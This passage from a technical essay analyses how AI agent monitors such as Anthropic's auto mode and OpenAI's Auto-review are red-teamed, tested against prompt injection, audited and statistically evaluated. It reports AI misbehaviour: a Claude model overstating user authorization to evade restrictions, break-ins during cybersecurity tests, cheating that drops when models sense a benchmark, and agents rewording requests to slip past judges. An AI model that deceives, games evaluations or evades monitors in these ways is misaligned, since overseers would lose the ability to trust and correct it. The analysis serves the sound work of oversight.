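The defender has a choice to make as well. Reviewing an action costs c, and catching a harmful one prevents harm h, so reviewing pays only if the base rate × recall × h is greater than c. If nobody cheats, review is a waste of money, and a defender who cuts it back makes cheating attractive again. When neither side can commit to a plan in advance, the game settles at the point where reviewing only just pays for itself:

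base rate = c ÷ (recall × h)

If a review costs 1 and prevents a harm of 10,000, the base rate settles at about 1.2 in 10,000. Cheaper or more accurate reviews lower that rate, but harsher penalties don't, because the defender needs less review to deter cheating and so reviews less. A defender who can commit to a review rate does better, because a rate just above the deterrence threshold makes cheating unprofitable. Software suits this commitment because a company can write the rate into its product and announce it.

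Random checks help because an adversary can learn from a fixed rule which actions are never reviewed. Auto mode never reviews ordinary edits to project files, so for harm done entirely through such edits, d is zero before the edit takes effect. If it reviewed a random 5% of them, each additional harmful edit would raise the agent's risk of being caught. By the repeated-attempt formula, an agent that made 20 harmful edits would have a 64% chance of at least one review, and a 57% chance that a judge with 83% recall and independent errors caught at least one edit.

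Deterrence requires an adversary with something to lose. Someone who hides instructions in a web page risks very little if a judge blocks the attempt. An honest mistake isn't a choice, so no penalty can deter it. A scheming model might hold back if it expected its developers to retrain or withdraw it after a detection, but that is speculation about what such a model would want. Random checks can still detect harm in all three cases, but to prevent it they have to happen before the action runs, because a later audit can't restore a deleted database.

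The system should choose which actions to review at random, but its verdicts should be consistent. If the judge decides afresh each time it sees the same request, every retry gives the agent another chance of approval. A system that remembers its denials avoids this for exact repeats, but the judge must still recognize close variants.

### Strategic classification

The theory of strategic classification covers a related problem, in which people or programs change what a classifier sees to get a better result. A borrower might open extra accounts to improve a credit score without becoming any more likely to repay a loan. In the standard model, applicants change their features whenever approval is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes.

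Suppose a judge scores actions from 0 to 100 for suspicion and denies those that score 60 or more. An agent can reword a request to lower its score by up to 15 points before the effort outweighs the benefit. Harmful actions that would have scored between 60 and 74 now pass. A designer who expects this can lower the threshold to 45, so that those actions fail again. But agents must then also reword requests for harmless actions that score between 45 and 59, or those requests will be denied as false alarms.

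A better defense is to base the verdict on features that are hard to change without also changing the harm. Auto mode leaves out the agent's prose, which is easy to rewrite, and now checks whether a push goes to a public, private or trusted destination. An agent that switches to a private destination gets a better score because the action is actually safer. The user's consent is harder to protect this way. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Claude Fable 5.1 overstated what a user had authorized in order to get past a restriction, and auto mode blocked at least one of them.

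### Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode

Defenders can look for weak spots before an adversary does. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for Anthropic in a pilot described in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). Its staff inserted failures of varying severity into recordings of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier would block them. They also used existing benchmarks and simulated attacks that took several steps.

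According to Anthropic, Apollo shared a set of successful attacks and recommendations, and Anthropic hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work. Apollo then retested the classifier on those attacks and on others that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, which would lower the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds from 32% to 20%.

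The unseen attacks are the better evidence, because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them. On these, the hardened classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original also missed 12% of this set, the hardened classifier would miss 6% + (2% × 88%), or just under 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same general type. Neither company reports how the hardening changed the false alarm rate, so part of the gain could come from a stricter threshold. Anthropic also warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were synthetic and more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

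Apollo asks when a monitor should intervene, which affects how many chances the judge gets. A monitor can block a risky change when the agent makes it, or wait until the agent runs or publishes the result. Acting early causes more false alarms because many risky-looking changes never lead to harm, but waiting leaves only a few steps at which to stop the attack. Apollo plans to repeat such campaigns when companies release new monitors or when agents become more dangerous.

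### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic and tried each one 10 times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a leak of private data or a fraudulent payment. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but 42 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

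The true success rate can be above zero even when no attempt succeeds. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate p at which n attempts would still produce no successes 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and p is roughly 3 ÷ n. For 720 independent attempts, the limit is about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario may not be independent. If they always give the same result, the sample is effectively 72 scenarios and the limit is about 4%. On that cautious assumption, Codex's result is equivalent to roughly 4 failures in 72, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1.5% to 14%, so the two products' ranges overlap.

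The clean record is also weak evidence about auto mode's judge, because the judge had almost nothing to stop. With permission checks switched off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which would be about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts across the three models. Codex's judge had more to stop, since 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in Full Access mode. Turning on Auto-review cut that rate by about 69%.

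Several details limit the comparison between the companies. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the test, but attacks developed on one Claude model might transfer better to other Claude models than to OpenAI's. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in their makers' own browser extensions. The test also doesn't cover the new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time on average in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which used an automated attacker trained by self-play. That is about a fifth of the rate Trajectory Labs measured in Full Access mode, which also suggests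 that such figures depend heavily on the attacks used.

Anthropic's browser tests tested auto mode harder. In July the company ran 129 scenarios 10 times each in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Without safeguards, attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, or about 406 of 1,290. With auto mode, one succeeded. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 29.7% to zero. This is good evidence that auto mode stops attacks that would otherwise work, although it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the judge and how much from the probes that scan incoming text. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and people had developed the attacks against a model without having to get past auto mode.

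An attacker who sets out to beat auto mode may succeed much more often. In August, Willison (2026) reported that the independent researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by his account, worked against it 80% of the time. This is consistent with the zero in 720, because the upper limit applies only to attacks like those in the sample.

Large samples don't remove this limitation. Willison (2026) also describes a public challenge in which people emailed a test agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, which would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.05% if the attempts were independent. VentureBeat reported a different test of the same model, in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

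## How the error rates can be measured

Many of the calculations so far use auto mode's 17% miss rate, which comes from only 52 real overeager actions. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Over that range, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts gets past the judge goes from 25% to 66%. Measuring the miss rate to within three percentage points would take about 600 such actions. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, agents would have to take about six million actions to produce 600 harmful ones, which someone would then have to find.

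Anthropic also used the 52 actions to tune the fast filter and to decide what the classifier should read, then reported miss rates on the same set. A design chosen because it does well on certain cases will usually do a little worse on new ones. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 80 tasks in which an agent uses tools for a simulated user. Adding planning and verification steps raised one model's success rate by 3.75 percentage points on the first 40 tasks, but by nothing on the other 40, which the researchers had set aside. Samples of 40 are too small to show that the extra steps are useless, but the first result alone would have made them look worthwhile.

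Averaging repeated runs of the same cases removes some of the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't add cases. The filter's reported miss rate of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but the sample still has only 52 actions. Xu and colleagues therefore count all runs of one task as a single unit. Even then, standard 95% intervals based on 40 tasks contained the true value only about 91% to 94% of the time in their simulations.

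### Proving that false alarms are rare

False alarm rates are easier to measure because harmless actions are plentiful. Auto mode denied 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, which gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5% if the errors are independent. If errors cluster within sessions, the sample contains less information than its size suggests:

effective sample size = number of actions ÷ (1 + (actions per session − 1) × correlation within sessions)

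With 50 actions per session and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 calls would be worth about 1,700 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 0.2% to 0.8%.

Confirming a very low error rate takes a very large test. By the 3 ÷ n rule used for the 720 attacks, showing that a detector meets Axelsson's target of 1 false alarm in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. If one false alarm occurs, the test needs about 474,000 cases.

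A good detector can easily fail this test. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 200,000, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of processing 300,000 cases without a false alarm. At a tenth of the target rate, the chance is 74%.

Someone also has to check that the cases really are harmless. If 1 real action in 10,000 is harmful, 300,000 unchecked actions would include about 30 harmful ones. A judge with 83% recall would deny about 25 of those, and the evaluator would count each correct denial as a false alarm.

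### What synthetic cases add and distort

Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review's recall on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few of the dangerous situations that matter most. They reported these results:

| Test | What counts as a catch | Recall |
|---|---|---:|
| Overeager actions | The judge denies the case | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection, three attack categories | The judge denies the case | 99.3% |
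| Prompt injection, all categories | The judge denies the case | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | The judge would deny any action in the run | 96.1% |

Synthetic cases let developers test a judge on harms that they could not responsibly wait for, such as the theft of a company's passwords. They can also give two versions of the judge the same thousand cases and see which one catches more. But whoever writes the cases decides how common and how difficult each kind of harm is, and those choices affect the average error rate.

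Only the lower prompt injection figure includes destructive deletions and data tampering. If these made up half of the cases, the judge's recall on them would be only about 81%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the judge allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with it. Some of these misses may therefore be labeling errors. But rechecking only the misses would reveal only the labeling errors that lower the judge's measured recall. Researchers would also need to recheck some of its catches, since it may have denied harmless actions that the test wrongly labeled harmful.

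The MonitoringBench figure is for whole runs, so recall per action could be much lower. If each run contained three harmful actions and the judge's errors were independent, a judge that caught 66% of harmful actions would catch 96% of the runs. Some catches could also be false alarms, like StepShield's early alerts. A judge that wrongly denies 1% of harmless actions would flag 18% of runs with 20 harmless actions through false alarms alone. A denial also counts as a catch even if it comes after the damage. OpenAI doesn't report how many cases any of the tests used, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals.

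Anthropic's synthetic test missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data thefts, a sample large enough to give a narrow interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%. This estimate is far more precise than the 17% miss rate on real overeager actions. But the two tests differ in both the kind of harm and how the cases arose, so the gap between their miss rates doesn't show how much easier synthetic cases are to catch.

### When nobody checks the approvals

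Verification bias can make a medical test look better than it is. It occurs when only people who test positive get the follow-up examination that would confirm the disease, so the study never counts the cases the test missed.

The same thing happens when a company investigates its monitor's alarms but not the actions that raised none. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful:

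| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 400 | 480 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 99,500 | 99,520 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The monitor catches 80 of the 100 harmful actions, so its recall is 80%. If staff check only the 480 flagged actions, they find those 80 but none of the 20 it missed, so its recall appears to be 100%. It would also appear to be 100% if the monitor had caught only one of the 100.

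Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions may have a milder form of this bias, because it could not include harmful actions that nobody denied or flagged. If people and the classifier tend to notice the same kinds of harm, the true miss rate is above 17%.

The search for Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests shows how misses can stay hidden. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the transcripts that the first search had missed only while gathering files to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The wider, tiered search that followed left about 472 million transcripts without a second look.

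The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check. But its recall could still be as low as 47%, even if the four were a random sample of all incidents. The four were not a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search.

### Auditing the actions that ran

In 1983 the statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for verification bias. It requires checking at least some of the cases that raised no alarm:

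harmful actions flagged = number flagged × share harmful among the flagged actions checked

harmful actions missed = number not flagged × share harmful among the unflagged actions checked

recall = harmful actions flagged ÷ (harmful actions flagged + harmful actions missed)

The correction works if the checked actions in each group are typical of that group. A random sample meets this condition, but user complaints don't, because people complain mostly about actions that went wrong. If staff check some kinds of action more often than others, they can apply the correction to each kind separately and add up the results.

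Harm is so rare among unflagged actions that an ordinary random audit tells the company very little. In the example, 20 of the 99,520 unflagged actions are harmful. An audit of 1,000 of them would turn out as follows:

| Harmful actions found | Probability | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 81.7% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 16.6% | 100 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 199 | 29% |

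The true recall is 80%, but none of the likely audit results would give an estimate close to that. An audit that finds no harmful actions shows only that the harmful share is probably below 3 in 1,000, which would still allow nearly 300 missed actions and a recall of about 21%. Even an audit of 10,000 actions would have a 12% chance of finding no harmful ones.

The usual remedy is to audit risky actions more often and then correct for the uneven sampling. Each harmful action that the auditors find counts as 1 ÷ (its chance of selection). Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged actions have high risk scores, and these include 16 of the 20 misses. The company audits 800 of the 2,000 and 200 of the other 97,520. Each harmful action found in the risky group then counts as 2,000 ÷ 800 = 2.5. The auditors would find about six on average, and the chance of finding none drops from 82% to well under 1%. About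 four times in five, they would find between four and eight in the risky group. If they find none in the other group, that gives a recall estimate between 80% and 89%.

A risk-weighted audit is weakest in the large group of actions with low risk scores. Each action sampled there represents 488, so finding a single harmful one would cut the estimated recall to around 14%. Finding none in 200 is still consistent with more than 1,400 missed harmful actions. The audit is therefore good at finding misses, but it can't give much assurance about misses that also have low risk scores.

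The score should use information that the judge didn't have, because an audit based on the judge's own suspicion would tend to overlook the same actions the judge missed. Auditors work after the fact, so they can look for signs such as a restored backup, a reversed code change or an angry message from the user.

In a tiered system, the company should audit separate samples of the actions that skipped the judge and the actions the judge approved, so that it can tell misses caused by gaps in coverage from misses caused by the judge's errors. Audits work best alongside other tests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several ways the company evaluates its monitors, including audits of current internal traffic, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and red-teaming.

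### Estimating the base rate from alarms

The base rate calculated from OpenAI's seven denials uses a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from imperfect test results. The formula subtracts the false alarm rate from the share flagged, then divides the result by recall minus the false alarm rate.

In the audit example, the monitor flags 0.48% of actions, its false alarm rate is 0.40% and its recall is 80%. The formula correctly gives a base rate of 0.1%. But false alarms make up five-sixths of the flagged actions, so a small error in estimating them can be larger than the 0.08% left after subtracting them.

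| False alarm rate used | Estimate if harm is rare (true value 0.1%) | Estimate if harm is common (true value 20%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3% | 0.23% | 20.1% |
| 0.4% | 0.10% | 20.0% |
| 0.5% | −0.03% | 19.9% |

The estimate for common harm barely changes, while the estimate for rare harm goes from more than double the true value to below zero. Estimating a base rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value would require knowing the false alarm rate to within about 0.016 percentage points. That would take about 600,000 actions that someone had confirmed to be harmless.

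The calculation becomes circular if the company instead uses real traffic that no one has checked. If it treats every denial as a false alarm, its estimated false alarm rate equals the share of traffic denied, so the formula gives a base rate of zero.

Checking the alarms works better when harm is rare. If staff review all 480 flagged actions and find 80 harmful ones, they can estimate the total number of harmful actions by dividing 80 by the recall. A recall of 80% gives a total of 100, while recalls from 70% to 91% give totals from 114 down to 88. This method still requires an estimate of recall, but it doesn't depend on the false alarm rate.

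### Approvals that users had already given

Trębacz and colleagues measured Auto-review's convenience by giving it requests that OpenAI's staff had already approved. It approved 99.1% of them. This is a reasonable measure of how often Auto-review would interrupt users, but it can't show whether its decisions were right, because people approve nearly everything, including some harmful actions.

Suppose users see 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and approve all the harmless ones and 86 of the harmful ones. A perfect judge would approve 9,900 of the 9,986 requests that users approved, for a score of 99.1%. A judge that approved everything would score 100%. A poor judge that approved all 86 harmful requests and denied 86 harmless ones would also score 99.1%.

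The company could learn more by having careful reviewers recheck every request on which the judge and the user disagreed, including those the user refused. The reviewers would also need to check a sample of the requests both approved, because the worst misses could be requests that a hurried user and a lenient judge both let through.

### Comparing sessions that were already flagged

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison has a different selection problem, because the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session for severity and for how clearly the user had asked for the action, and manual approval did worse at every severity level tested.

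These percentages are the pipeline's precision in each mode, so they depend on how many harmless sessions it flags as well as on how much harm occurs. An invented example with 100,000 sessions in each mode shows how much this can matter:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sessions with serious harm | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 1,190 | 3,253 |
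| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The table reproduces Anthropic's result even though the two modes are equally safe in this example. For false alarms to explain the whole gap, the pipeline would have to wrongly flag harmless sessions about 2.7 times as often in auto mode as in the other mode. That could happen if auto mode sessions are longer and give the pipeline more chances to raise an alarm.

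The selection could also hide some of auto mode's benefit. If people trust it with longer and riskier tasks, a per-session comparison doesn't adjust for the added length and risk. Errors by the grading model could also shrink the apparent gap. If the grader wrongly found serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions and caught 90% of the real cases, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give corrected rates of about 4.9% and 0.5%. The difference would then be roughly elevenfold instead of 2.6-fold.

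The result is still some evidence in auto mode's favor, because nothing published suggests that the pipeline's errors differ by as much as a factor of 2.7. A stronger study would assign the mode at random, count harmful sessions as a share of all sessions, and audit some of the sessions that the pipeline had not flagged. Anthropic could have run such a study while making auto mode the default, by switching a random group of accounts first.

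### When reviewers disagree about harm

All of these methods assume that someone can say which actions were harmful. Researchers often measure how well reviewers agree with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when two reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The correction for chance matters when harm is rare. If two reviewers each called a random 7.7% of actions harmful, they would still agree on about 86% of actions, because both would call most of them harmless.

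Caldwell and colleagues report a kappa of 0.64 among the five security testers in ScopeJudge, the test of judges for hacking agents. At the testers' 7.7% violation rate, that kappa means two testers agreed on about 95% of the calls. But when one tester labeled a call a violation, another agreed only about two-thirds of the time. The panel split on about 580 calls, more than the roughly 380 that the majority labeled as violations.

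Turan found a kappa of 0.52 for the 125 actions in his study of reviewer fatigue. His three reviewers were the same language model, told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic or a strict compliance reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. The majority's label matched Turan's own for 74% of the actions. The prompts asked for different attitudes to risk, so they caused some of the disagreement between reviewers. The kappa also isn't directly comparable with 0.64, because these reviewers chose among three labels and judged a set weighted toward difficult cases. The study does show that reviewers can disagree because they accept different amounts of risk, even when they agree about what a command does.

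Label errors distort measured recall most when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and reviewers label all of those correctly but mislabel 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful. That adds about 100 false harmful labels to the 100 correct ones. A perfect judge would approve the mislabeled actions, so its measured recall would be 50%. If 7.7% of actions were harmful, as in ScopeJudge, the same error rate would lower its measured recall only to about 99%.

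Disagreement between judges can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the right answers. Two experts who disagree can't both be entirely right, though two who agree may both be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows how counts of their answers can prove that at least one of them falls below a required accuracy. For example, if one judge denies 7 of 720 actions and another denies 30, they must disagree on at least 23. Each disagreement is a mistake by one of them, so at least one judge has made 12 or more mistakes. This assumes that every action has a correct label, which reviewers may dispute when requests are vague.

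An evaluator can limit the problem by reporting results separately for actions on which all reviewers agreed and actions on which they disagreed. A miss on a case where all reviewers agreed is clearly the judge's error. A high miss rate on the disputed cases may mean that the policy needs rewriting before anyone can measure how well the judge follows it.

### Agents that suspect a test

If an agent behaves differently because it suspects a test, the test isn't representative, even with perfect labels. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before release, watches for this. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes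 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internal activity appeared to connect its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, this doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

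*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the effect directly in an environment that tempted models to cheat on a task. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one environment.

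By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance. Telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one changed performance substantially, in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose had some of the largest gaps between tests and real use.

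The two results may be compatible, because peralice's added line also told the model what the benchmark measured. Together they suggest that what an agent believes about a test's purpose matters more than whether it knows it is being tested. They also mean evaluators can't assume that tests always make agents look safer than they are.

For a tiered monitor, these effects mainly distort the base rate and the mix of harmful actions. Once actions are recorded, the agent's later suspicions can't affect a judge's recall on them, although the agent may have suspected a test when it took them. The judge, also an AI model, might treat an obviously artificial case differently, but these experiments tested only agents.

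Looking only at runs in which the agent showed no suspicion doesn't solve the problem. The scenarios in those runs may differ in other ways, such as offering less temptation, and an agent can suspect a test without writing it down. There may also be few such runs. If a model considers the possibility of a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 are left, and even if none of those showed harm, the true harm rate could still be about 7%.
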